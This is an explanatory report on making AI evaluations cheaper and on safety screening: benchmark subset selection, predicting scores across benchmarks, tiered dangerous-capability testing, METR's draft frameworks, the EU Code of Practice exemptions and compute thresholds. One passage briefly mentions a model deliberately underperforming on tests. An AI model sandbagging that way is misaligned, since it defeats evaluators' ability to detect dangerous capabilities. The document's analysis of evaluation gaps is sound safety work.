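Shortening a test saves more when each task takes an AI agent a long time, but such tests also have fewer tasks and fewer tested agents to learn from. *cua-speedrun* (2026) compares ways of choosing 32 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a computer. It predicts each of nine agents' scores from the results of the other eight. The average error was 4.4 points for the best method and 6.0 for a random sample. A method inspired by item response theory did worse than random, with an error of 8.1 points, perhaps because eight agents are too few to estimate the tasks' properties.

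Running only 50 of the 295 tasks cut the running time to 15% of the original, but the results identified only two of the three agents with the best combinations of speed and accuracy. A method can predict most scores well and still miss one of the few agents evaluators most want to find.

A short test suite preserves rankings better than scores. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports that 40 tasks, which need 17% of the runs of a full evaluation, ranked 24 entries in nearly the same order as the full set (Kendall's τ of 0.95). *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) covers eight agent benchmarks and more than 70 model configurations. According to the summary in *MemRiskBench* (2026), Ndzomga found that rankings held up when the software around the model changed or newer agents arrived, but score predictions got worse. Ndzomga's method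 keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed. This removes 44% to 70% of the tasks and gives a rank correlation of about 0.94 with the full results.

This filter would remove the wrong tasks from a safety test. If only one agent in 20 has ever completed a certain network attack, the task does little to help rank ordinary agents, so the filter drops it. But that task may best show whether a new agent is dangerous.

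The same problem affects tasks that nearly every agent passes. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, at least 95% of the entries passed each of 28 tasks, 26 of which test whether an agent resists unsafe pressure or reports misconduct. The paper treats the 28 tasks as candidates for replacement because they do little to help rank the models. Replacing them makes sense for a ranking, but a single failure could be important for safety.

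Some researchers use more than agents' past scores. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) estimates a new agent's ability by adding a number for its language model to a number for the software around it, both derived from other agents' results. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, this estimate was made before the agent had attempted any task and was as accurate as one based on about ten randomly chosen tasks. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) also uses records of how earlier agents approached each task. These methods could help most when each attempt is expensive, but they assume that a model and software will behave in a new combination much as they did in others.

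### Predicting one test from others

Evaluators save more if they can skip a whole test and predict its score. The ECI can do this, and Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain how it works. The predicted score of model m on benchmark b is:

score = S(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

This is the item response formula from earlier, where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope and S is the S-shaped curve.

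Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They chose all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to minimize the squared prediction errors, with a penalty that discourages extreme values. The predictions would stay the same if every capability and difficulty rose by the same amount, or if the scale were stretched and the slopes reduced to match. They therefore fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index uses the same approach with different units.

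Old and new models rarely have scores on the same benchmarks, but chains of overlapping benchmarks connect them. If a 2023 model and a 2024 model share some benchmarks, and the 2024 model shares others with a 2025 model, the formula can place all three on one scale.

In cross-validation, which predicts scores left out of the fit, the mean squared error was 0.0098. That corresponds to a typical error of about 10 points out of 100. The index also predicted METR's time horizons better than most single benchmarks did. It accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 benchmarks with enough data.

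Some of the larger errors fit the differences between developers described earlier. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher. Ho and colleagues left out systems heavily optimised for one benchmark, so their error figures don't show how well the formula would predict such systems' scores.

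The program also handles new and very hard benchmarks poorly. Few models score well on them, so it has little information about where scores will start to rise, and Ho and colleagues think it probably overestimates their difficulty. If nearly every model scores close to zero on a test of a dangerous capability, the same bias would make the formula predict too low a score for the first model that has the capability.

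Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, allow for more than one ability. They used about 100 public models and reduced their scores on standard benchmarks to a few principal components, usually three. They then predicted scores on a harder task with an S-shaped curve:

score = S(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ + k)

Here the c's are the model's three components, and the program estimates the weights w and the constant k from models that have attempted the harder task. To extend the prediction to larger models, Ruan and colleagues assume that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn training compute into these capabilities. They report that this approach accurately predicted how well models such as GPT-4 perform as agents, using only simpler tests that don't involve agents. Some abilities that had seemed to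 emerge suddenly in large models followed smooth curves, which they could predict from small models.

Later work supports the idea of a few components but shows practical limits. Kearns's comparison, described earlier, found that principal components predicted new tasks much better than model size did. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, point out that Ruan and colleagues' method needs a separate predictor for each harder task, as well as results for every model on the same standard benchmarks, which developers of new models rarely publish.

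Zeng and Papailiopoulos's own method, BenchPress, can use whatever scores are available. They collected results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with 77% of the scores missing. BenchPress gives each model two numbers (u) and each benchmark two numbers (v), and predicts a score s roughly from:

log[s / (1 − s)] = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

The program finds the best numbers for the models while holding the benchmarks' numbers fixed, then does the reverse, and repeats. Given scores on only five benchmarks (GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1), it predicted the rest with a median error of 3.9 points. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also used earlier data and five scores per model to predict the other scores of 27 newly released models, with a median error of 4.8 points. That is a good result for new models. Some of the error comes from the data, since running the same benchmark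 with different software can change a score by more than 5 points.

A median error doesn't show how large the worst errors are. Half the predictions could be within 4 points while a few are off by 40. BenchPress can also give a 90% prediction interval for each score, which is more useful for safety. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that predictions are more reliable when a benchmark has many published scores and similar benchmarks and models exist. Tests of dangerous capabilities probably have fewer of all three. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also caution that inferring a benchmark's score from others doesn't make the benchmark unnecessary, because running it can still show where a model fails.

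Predicting from a single test is much less precise. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) uses SWE-bench Verified to predict scores on GPQA Diamond across 34 models. The correlation is 0.72, but the 95% prediction interval extends 16.2 points either side of the predicted score. For a model that scores 60% on SWE-bench Verified, the predicted score on GPQA Diamond is 77%, with an interval of 61% to 93%.

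### Reducing five tests to two

Here are invented scores, in per cent, for four earlier models and a new one.

| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Coding | Reasoning | Virology | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 32 | 36 | 34 | 12 | 30.4 |
| 2 | 52 | 43 | 44 | 50 | 9 | 39.6 |
| 3 | 63 | 57 | 59 | 58 | 11 | 49.6 |
| 4 | 75 | 70 | 74 | 71 | 12 | 60.4 |
| New | 66 | 59 | 63 | 60 | 32 | 56.0 |

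Suppose an evaluator can afford only two tests, and a score of 30% on virology would be cause for alarm. For the four earlier models, the average of knowledge and maths predicts the overall average very well. The best-fitting line is:

overall average = 2 + 0.8 × (average of knowledge and maths)

Its error is 0.4 points for each of the four. The evaluator drops coding and reasoning because their scores closely follow the others, and virology because its scores hardly vary.

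The new model averages 62.5 on knowledge and maths, so its predicted overall average is 52. The true average is 56, so the prediction is 4 points too low. Across all five models the average error is only 1.1 points, and the median is still 0.4. But the evaluator does not learn that the new model scored 32% on virology, when the earlier scores suggested about 11%.

The evaluator could instead have kept the knowledge and virology tests, used the knowledge score to predict maths, coding and reasoning, and added the actual virology score. The average error for the earlier models would have risen from 0.4 to 0.6 points, but for the new model it would have fallen from 4 points to about 0.5, and the evaluator would have seen the dangerous virology score.

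The four earlier models' results would not have led a standard method to make that choice. Such methods search for the subset with the smallest average error over known models, and none of those four was unusually good at virology. Even if a few had been, an extra 20 points on one test would raise the overall average by only 4 points with five tests, and by 0.4 with 50.

### An objective for a safety suite

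A suite that tests for danger has a different purpose from one that ranks models. It must not miss a rare high score in a dangerous domain, even if that makes its estimates of ordinary abilities less accurate. If y is a model's true score in a domain and ŷ is the score estimated from the short suite, a better objective is to minimise:

largest value of (y − ŷ), over all dangerous domains and all plausible models

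This measure counts only underestimates, because those errors can hide a danger. It takes the largest error instead of the average, so accurate estimates in nine domains can't make up for a bad one in the tenth. In the example, dropping virology gives a largest underestimate of about 21 points, and keeping it gives zero, apart from any error in the test itself.

*Lost in Aggregation* (2026), which concerns models for structured data rather than safety, makes a similar case for looking at individual domains. It argues for comparing each model with the best performance on each dataset, so that a model with a mediocre average can still count as irreplaceable if no other model matches it on one dataset. A safety evaluator could likewise check whether a short suite still identifies the highest-scoring model in each dangerous domain.

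Including every kind of task in the short suite helps, but may not be enough. *A Taxonomy and Taxonomy-Guided Benchmark Reduction for Spreadsheet Tasks* (2026) selects tasks to preserve the range of skills tested as well as the pass rate. In *MemRiskBench*, however, a sample with tasks from every category of risk scored only 0.345 for detecting high-risk models. A category such as "cyberattacks" can contain many easy tasks and a few that matter, and a small sample may contain only the easy ones.

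"All plausible models" is the difficult part of the objective. If evaluators calculate the largest error only over models they have already tested, they will underestimate the risk from a new kind of specialist. They could add artificial cases by fine-tuning models to be good in one dangerous domain and ordinary elsewhere, then checking whether the short suite detects that strength. This is like the positive control described earlier, but with a separate one for each domain. Such fine-tuning would be hazardous in some domains, so evaluators might have to use a harmless substitute, such as an obscure branch of chemistry.

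Without such cases, the safest approach is to test each dangerous domain directly and use predictions only for the others. Evaluators can still shorten the test for a dangerous domain by using a random sample of its questions. A random sample of 100 questions from a long test estimates the full score to within about 10 percentage points at 95% confidence, regardless of how earlier models performed.

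However, a random sample can miss the few questions that matter most. Suppose that ten of a test's 500 questions cover the hardest steps in making a pathogen. A random sample of 50 has about a 35% chance of including none of them. Evaluators should therefore always ask those ten and sample from the rest, even if every earlier model got all ten wrong and the questions therefore don't help rank models.

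## Deciding which costly dangerous-capability tests to skip

A developer that produces many versions of a model can't put all of them through laboratory trials and simulated network attacks. It can use tiered testing instead, running a cheap screening test on every version and giving the costly evaluation to those that score above a set threshold. It also fully evaluates a random sample of the remaining versions to check whether the screening test misses dangerous capabilities.

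### What tiered testing costs

Suppose a developer has 50 versions, a screen costs 1 unit and a full evaluation costs 100. Fully evaluating every version would cost 5,000. If the developer instead screens all 50, fully evaluates the 10 that score above the screening threshold, and audits 4 of the other 40 with full evaluations, it spends 50 + 1,000 + 400 = 1,450.

The audit is unlikely to catch a single miss. If one of the 40 versions has the dangerous capability, there is a one in ten chance that it is among the four audited. Auditing more versions raises that chance, but it raises the cost in the same proportion.

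| Plan | Escalated | Audited | Total cost | Chance of catching a given missed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 4 of 40 | 1,450 | 10% |
| Larger audit | 10 | 20 of 40 | 3,050 | 50% |
| More capable models | 40 | 1 of 10 | 4,150 | 10% |

In the last row, models have improved and most of them pass the screen, so the developer still pays for nearly all the full evaluations.

Audits are better at detecting a fault that recurs. If ten of the 40 versions have the capability and the screen misses all ten, an audit of four versions has a 70% chance of including at least one of them. But an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that the screen works. If none of the four audited versions has the capability, as many as 20 of the 40 could still have it, at 95% confidence. A developer can get a tighter limit by pooling the results of many audits, if the versions are similar enough.

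Choosing some of the audited versions by score may also help. A dangerous model that fails the screen by bad luck will probably score just below the threshold, so auditing the highest-scoring exempt versions should catch more of these. A model that fails because of poor elicitation or specialised training could score much lower. With four audits, a developer might audit the two highest scorers and choose the other two at random.

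In the original plan, the screens account for only 50 of the 1,450 units. A better 5-unit screen, with a quick test in each dangerous domain, would raise the total to 1,650. That is still a third of what evaluating everything would take, so the developer has little reason to rely on a general benchmark alone.

### An exemption for models behind the frontier

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft policy for developers whose models are well behind the leading ones. Under this policy, a developer considers a model safe to develop and release, as far as catastrophic risks are concerned, if it meets three conditions:

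1. It scores below a set line on every one of several general benchmarks, such as MMLU and tests of maths and programming. The lines are somewhat below the best scores of early 2024.
2. It scores below a set line on every one of several cheap benchmarks related to chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. These lines are well below the scores of human experts and of leading models from early 2024.
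3. It has had no special training on chemical or biological data, such as genetic sequences.

If a model fails any of these conditions, the developer has to begin full evaluations. The dates and benchmarks are only examples, and METR leaves the cut-offs blank for developers to fill in.

This is a better screen than a general score alone. The second condition tests each dangerous domain directly, and the third excludes one known kind of specialist. Requiring low scores on every test also makes the screen less likely to miss a dangerous model, although how much less depends on why such models score low. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of scoring below the line on each of three tests. If the failures are independent, it has a 0.8% chance of scoring below all three lines. If they all have the same cause, such as poor prompting, the chance is still 20%.

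METR acknowledges that simple benchmarks are "only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities". A model's margin below a threshold can also shrink quickly. In METR's reference scores for ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures, GPT-4o scored 57.4% and human experts scored 79%. OpenAI's next major model, o1-preview, scored 73.1%, which closed nearly three-quarters of the gap. METR therefore asks developers to forecast how much more computing power their models would need to cross each threshold, and to discuss the forecasts with an outside auditor every three to six months.

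METR suggests two ways to argue that a model still lacks a dangerous capability after it has crossed a threshold. One is to show that the model fails at prerequisite tasks, even when evaluators put as much effort into elicitation as a malicious actor with the model's weights might. The other is to compare the model's general capabilities with those of a model that evaluators have already tested. The comparison takes much less work, but it works only if the new model isn't unusually strong in the dangerous domain, which is what the evaluator is trying to find out.

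### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced models. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, and its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

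The code reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The comparison is separate for each risk, so a model might qualify for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set three conditions for the reference model:

1. It was on the market before the code's publication, or it has completed a full risk assessment that found its risks acceptable and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
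2. The developer has sufficient visibility into its characteristics, such as its architecture, capabilities, propensities and safeguards. The code assumes this for a developer's own models, and for others if the developer has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the model's parameters.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three more:

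1. After identifying the risks, the developer doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different scenario in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. On relevant light-weight benchmarks that are at least state of the art, the new model's scores are all "lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference model. The developer may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
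3. There are no known differences between the models, for example in architecture, capabilities or safeguards, that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk materially. Nor are there other reasonable grounds to believe that the new model's risk is materially higher.

The developer also has to leave a safety margin wide enough to account for uncertainty, including measurement error. The benchmarks can be lightweight, but the developer has to run them under the code's rules for full evaluations, which require serious elicitation.

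A model that qualifies doesn't need testing by independent outside evaluators for that risk. Its developer also doesn't have to give such evaluators free access after release or publish a summary of the model's safety report. The developer must still assess the model and justify the comparison to the AI Office, so the exemptions reduce outside scrutiny more than internal testing. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which shows how a developer might apply the code, goes further and lets the developer use lighter evaluations to confirm that the model stays within established limits.

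*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains the purpose using Anthropic's three sizes of model. If the company can show that Opus, the largest, is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet and Haiku, it should have little extra to do for those two.

The benchmark condition assumes that a model scoring no higher than the reference on the light benchmarks is also no better at the dangerous task. This is a strong assumption, because even a high correlation allows many exceptions. The model with the lower general capability score would still score higher on hazardous biology knowledge in about 15% of randomly chosen pairs, given the correlation Ren and colleagues found between the two and assuming a bell-shaped joint distribution.

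Exceptions should be much rarer when a developer trains a small and a large model on the same data with the same methods, because the small one has had little opportunity to become better than the large one at anything. The exemption seems reasonable in that case. When the training differs, the developer has to rely more on the last condition, which covers only known differences. A developer could meet that condition in good faith without realising that its new reinforcement learning tasks have improved a model's hacking ability.

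The official text doesn't specify which benchmarks count as "relevant", but the online version in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires benchmarks of both general capabilities and capabilities specific to the risk. A developer would be wise to run both kinds whichever wording applies, since a general benchmark could miss an improvement confined to one domain.

Allowing minor increases could also let them accumulate. If each model could serve as the reference for the next, ten one-point increases would total ten points without a full assessment. The code seems to prevent this by requiring any reference model released after the code to have completed the full process. However, it doesn't explicitly cover such chains, and models released before the code can serve as references without having gone through that process.

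If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. The developer's model could therefore remain on the market for up to six months after the justification for skipping those parts no longer holds.

The code also exempts developers from its security measures for a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This makes sense if the model is worse at everything, since a thief would gain little. But if "inferior" means a lower general score, a model that was unusually good at biology could go without protection.

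### Training compute as a screen

The crudest screen in use is the amount of computation used to train a model. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A common rule of thumb estimates this total by multiplying the model's parameters by its training tokens, then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would use about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold.

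A compute threshold has an advantage over every test because developers can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, and neither poor prompting nor deliberate underperformance by the model can lower the figure. But the threshold doesn't account for what the training data contained or how good the methods were. Better methods let developers get more capability from the same compute, so a new model below the threshold may be more capable than an older one above it.

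The threshold is also likely to cover too many models. In a statement that appears with the Future of Life Institute's version, the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter say they assumed the chapter's duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed the threshold within a few years. They suggest raising it, giving developers a quick way to contest the presumption, or using measures of capability.

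Raising the threshold would keep the rule focused on the leading models, which fits the Act's definition of systemic risk. But a model that could help someone make a weapon doesn't become less dangerous when a more capable model comes out, so a threshold that rises with the frontier would be safe only if society's defences improved as quickly as the models. METR's draft for pre-frontier developers avoids this problem by comparing models with a fixed point, such as the frontier of early 2024, but fewer new models qualify each year.

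Compute can also determine when to test again. METR's two drafts use "effective compute", which counts improvements in training methods as extra computing power. The example framework for the EU code suggests light tests each time effective compute doubles. The pre-frontier draft calls for a full evaluation whenever effective compute reaches four times that of the last fully evaluated model, and at least every six months. The six-month rule is meant to catch improvements that use little compute, such as better tools.

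### Developers' early-warning tests

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares developers' safety frameworks and finds that nine, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, set capability thresholds. It also notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most of the others. Outsiders can check a fixed score more easily, but its usefulness depends on how well the benchmark measures the capability.

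METR's pre-frontier draft describes how a developer can use a benchmark to decide whether a model needs a costly dangerous-capability evaluation. For each dangerous capability, the developer publishes two benchmark scores: its best estimate of what a model with the capability would score, and a lower score below which it is confident that a model lacks the capability. If these were 70% and 50%, a model scoring 45% could skip the costly evaluation, but one scoring 60% would need it, even though 60% is below the expected score for a model with the capability.

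The gap between the two scores is a safety margin, and how wide to make it depends on the miss rates and costs discussed earlier.

### Ruling out dangers at the frontier

Early-warning tests have become much less useful for skipping evaluations of the leading models, because these models now succeed at them. According to METR's example framework, the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think all decided in 2025 that their models might have reached a threshold for helping non-experts with biological weapons, and added safeguards as a precaution.

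The framework suggests treating any model with similar scores on biology benchmarks as having reached that level, unless other evidence, such as a laboratory study, indicates otherwise. This reverses the usual role of the costly evaluation, because a high benchmark score is enough to require safeguards and the developer needs the costly evaluation only if it wants to show that they are unnecessary. The randomised laboratory trial described earlier is the right kind of study, but its results were too imprecise to rule out that even mid-2025 models gave novices substantial help.

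OpenAI made similar decisions about cyber capability in 2026. In February, it treated a model as "High" in this area for the first time, as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. On 7 August, it said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra would reach the next level, "Critical". It also paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level.

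Saying that a model's developer cannot rule out a capability is a weaker claim than saying the model has it, and it may be true only because no available test is hard enough. It was still a sensible reason to add controls. If OpenAI had waited for proof, Astra would have spent more than three weeks under weaker controls when it already had the capability or was close to it. The drawback is that some models will get safeguards they don't need. We can't tell from the precautionary decision on GPT-5.3-Codex whether that model needed them.

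Anthropic judged that its models had reached one of its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but not the next, which concerns novel weapons. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 says that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This makes it harder to argue that the model is below the next threshold, because a test of existing knowledge can no longer support that argument if the model already has that knowledge. The developer needs evidence about whether the model can help create something new.

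Several easier tests are no longer useful for ruling out dangers because models now score too high on them. OpenAI's o1 already scored well above the expert baseline on WMDP's hazardous-knowledge questions. In METR's example framework from August 2025, the suggested danger level for cybersecurity is solving half of the challenges that take a typical expert eight hours. Claude Mythos Preview's results on AISI's longest tasks passed that level by May 2026, and GPT-6 Astra has since reached the maximum score on Irregular's simulated network attacks.

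A weaker model's failure on any of these tests would still be informative. For the leading models, evaluators need harder tests. These take a long time to build and, like AISI's Zero Energy, may not stay useful for long.

Developers can also skip some costly tests of their most capable models by assuming that a model has the dangerous capability and applying the safeguards for it. Tests are then most useful for models of intermediate capability, where the results could change which safeguards are applied. But a developer that assumes a model has reached one level of capability still has to find out whether it has reached the next. It also has to test whether the safeguards work, which may be as expensive as the evaluation it skipped.

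### Exemptions or direct tests in every domain

The main argument for exemptions is that skilled evaluators are scarce, so time regulators spend on harmless models is taken from models that may be dangerous. Under the EU's code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. At 20 days each, one team would need 1,000 working days, or about four years, to evaluate 50 versions in turn, and 280 days to evaluate the 14 versions from the original tiered plan. The code's drafters also think the AI Office has too few staff, and recommend expanding its safety unit to 100 people.

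*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks in General-Purpose AI Models* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, recommends tiered testing for similar reasons. Developers would run the more rigorous and costly safety tests only on models that exceed a capability threshold or that they intend for high-risk uses. The study gives its author's view, not the Commission's.

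Vanschoren also warns that a model below the frontier on general benchmarks may still be dangerous, for example by helping someone carry out a cyberattack. This is hard to reconcile with using general capability to decide which models get the costly tests. A model with a low general score and only ordinary planned uses would skip those tests even if it was unusually good at attacking networks. Vanschoren's own example suggests using tests designed for specific risks. A general reasoning test might not reveal that a model can produce dangerous biological information, but a test designed for that risk would.

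Existing benchmarks may not be enough for this purpose. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to match 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks with the capabilities and propensities in the EU's list of systemic risks. They found a poor match, and point out that the benchmarks' designers did not intend them to measure those risks. A developer could therefore run many ordinary tests and still learn little about some of the risks on the list.

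Running a quick direct test in every dangerous domain seems easier to justify than exempting models on general scores alone. Direct tests catch models with specialised abilities that a general screen misses, and in the worked example they added only 200 units to a cost of 1,450. There is also a good case for exempting models from the full evaluation if they do badly on the direct tests after serious elicitation. Exemptions are easiest to justify for smaller versions of a model that has already had a full evaluation, and hardest for models trained with new methods or on specialised data.

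Some domains have no quick test that is both safe and realistic. For laboratory work, a developer could run a trial on its most capable model and check that the other versions score no higher on written knowledge tests. If the model gave no substantial help in the trial, that would support skipping the trial for the other versions, but not for a later model that scored higher on the written tests.
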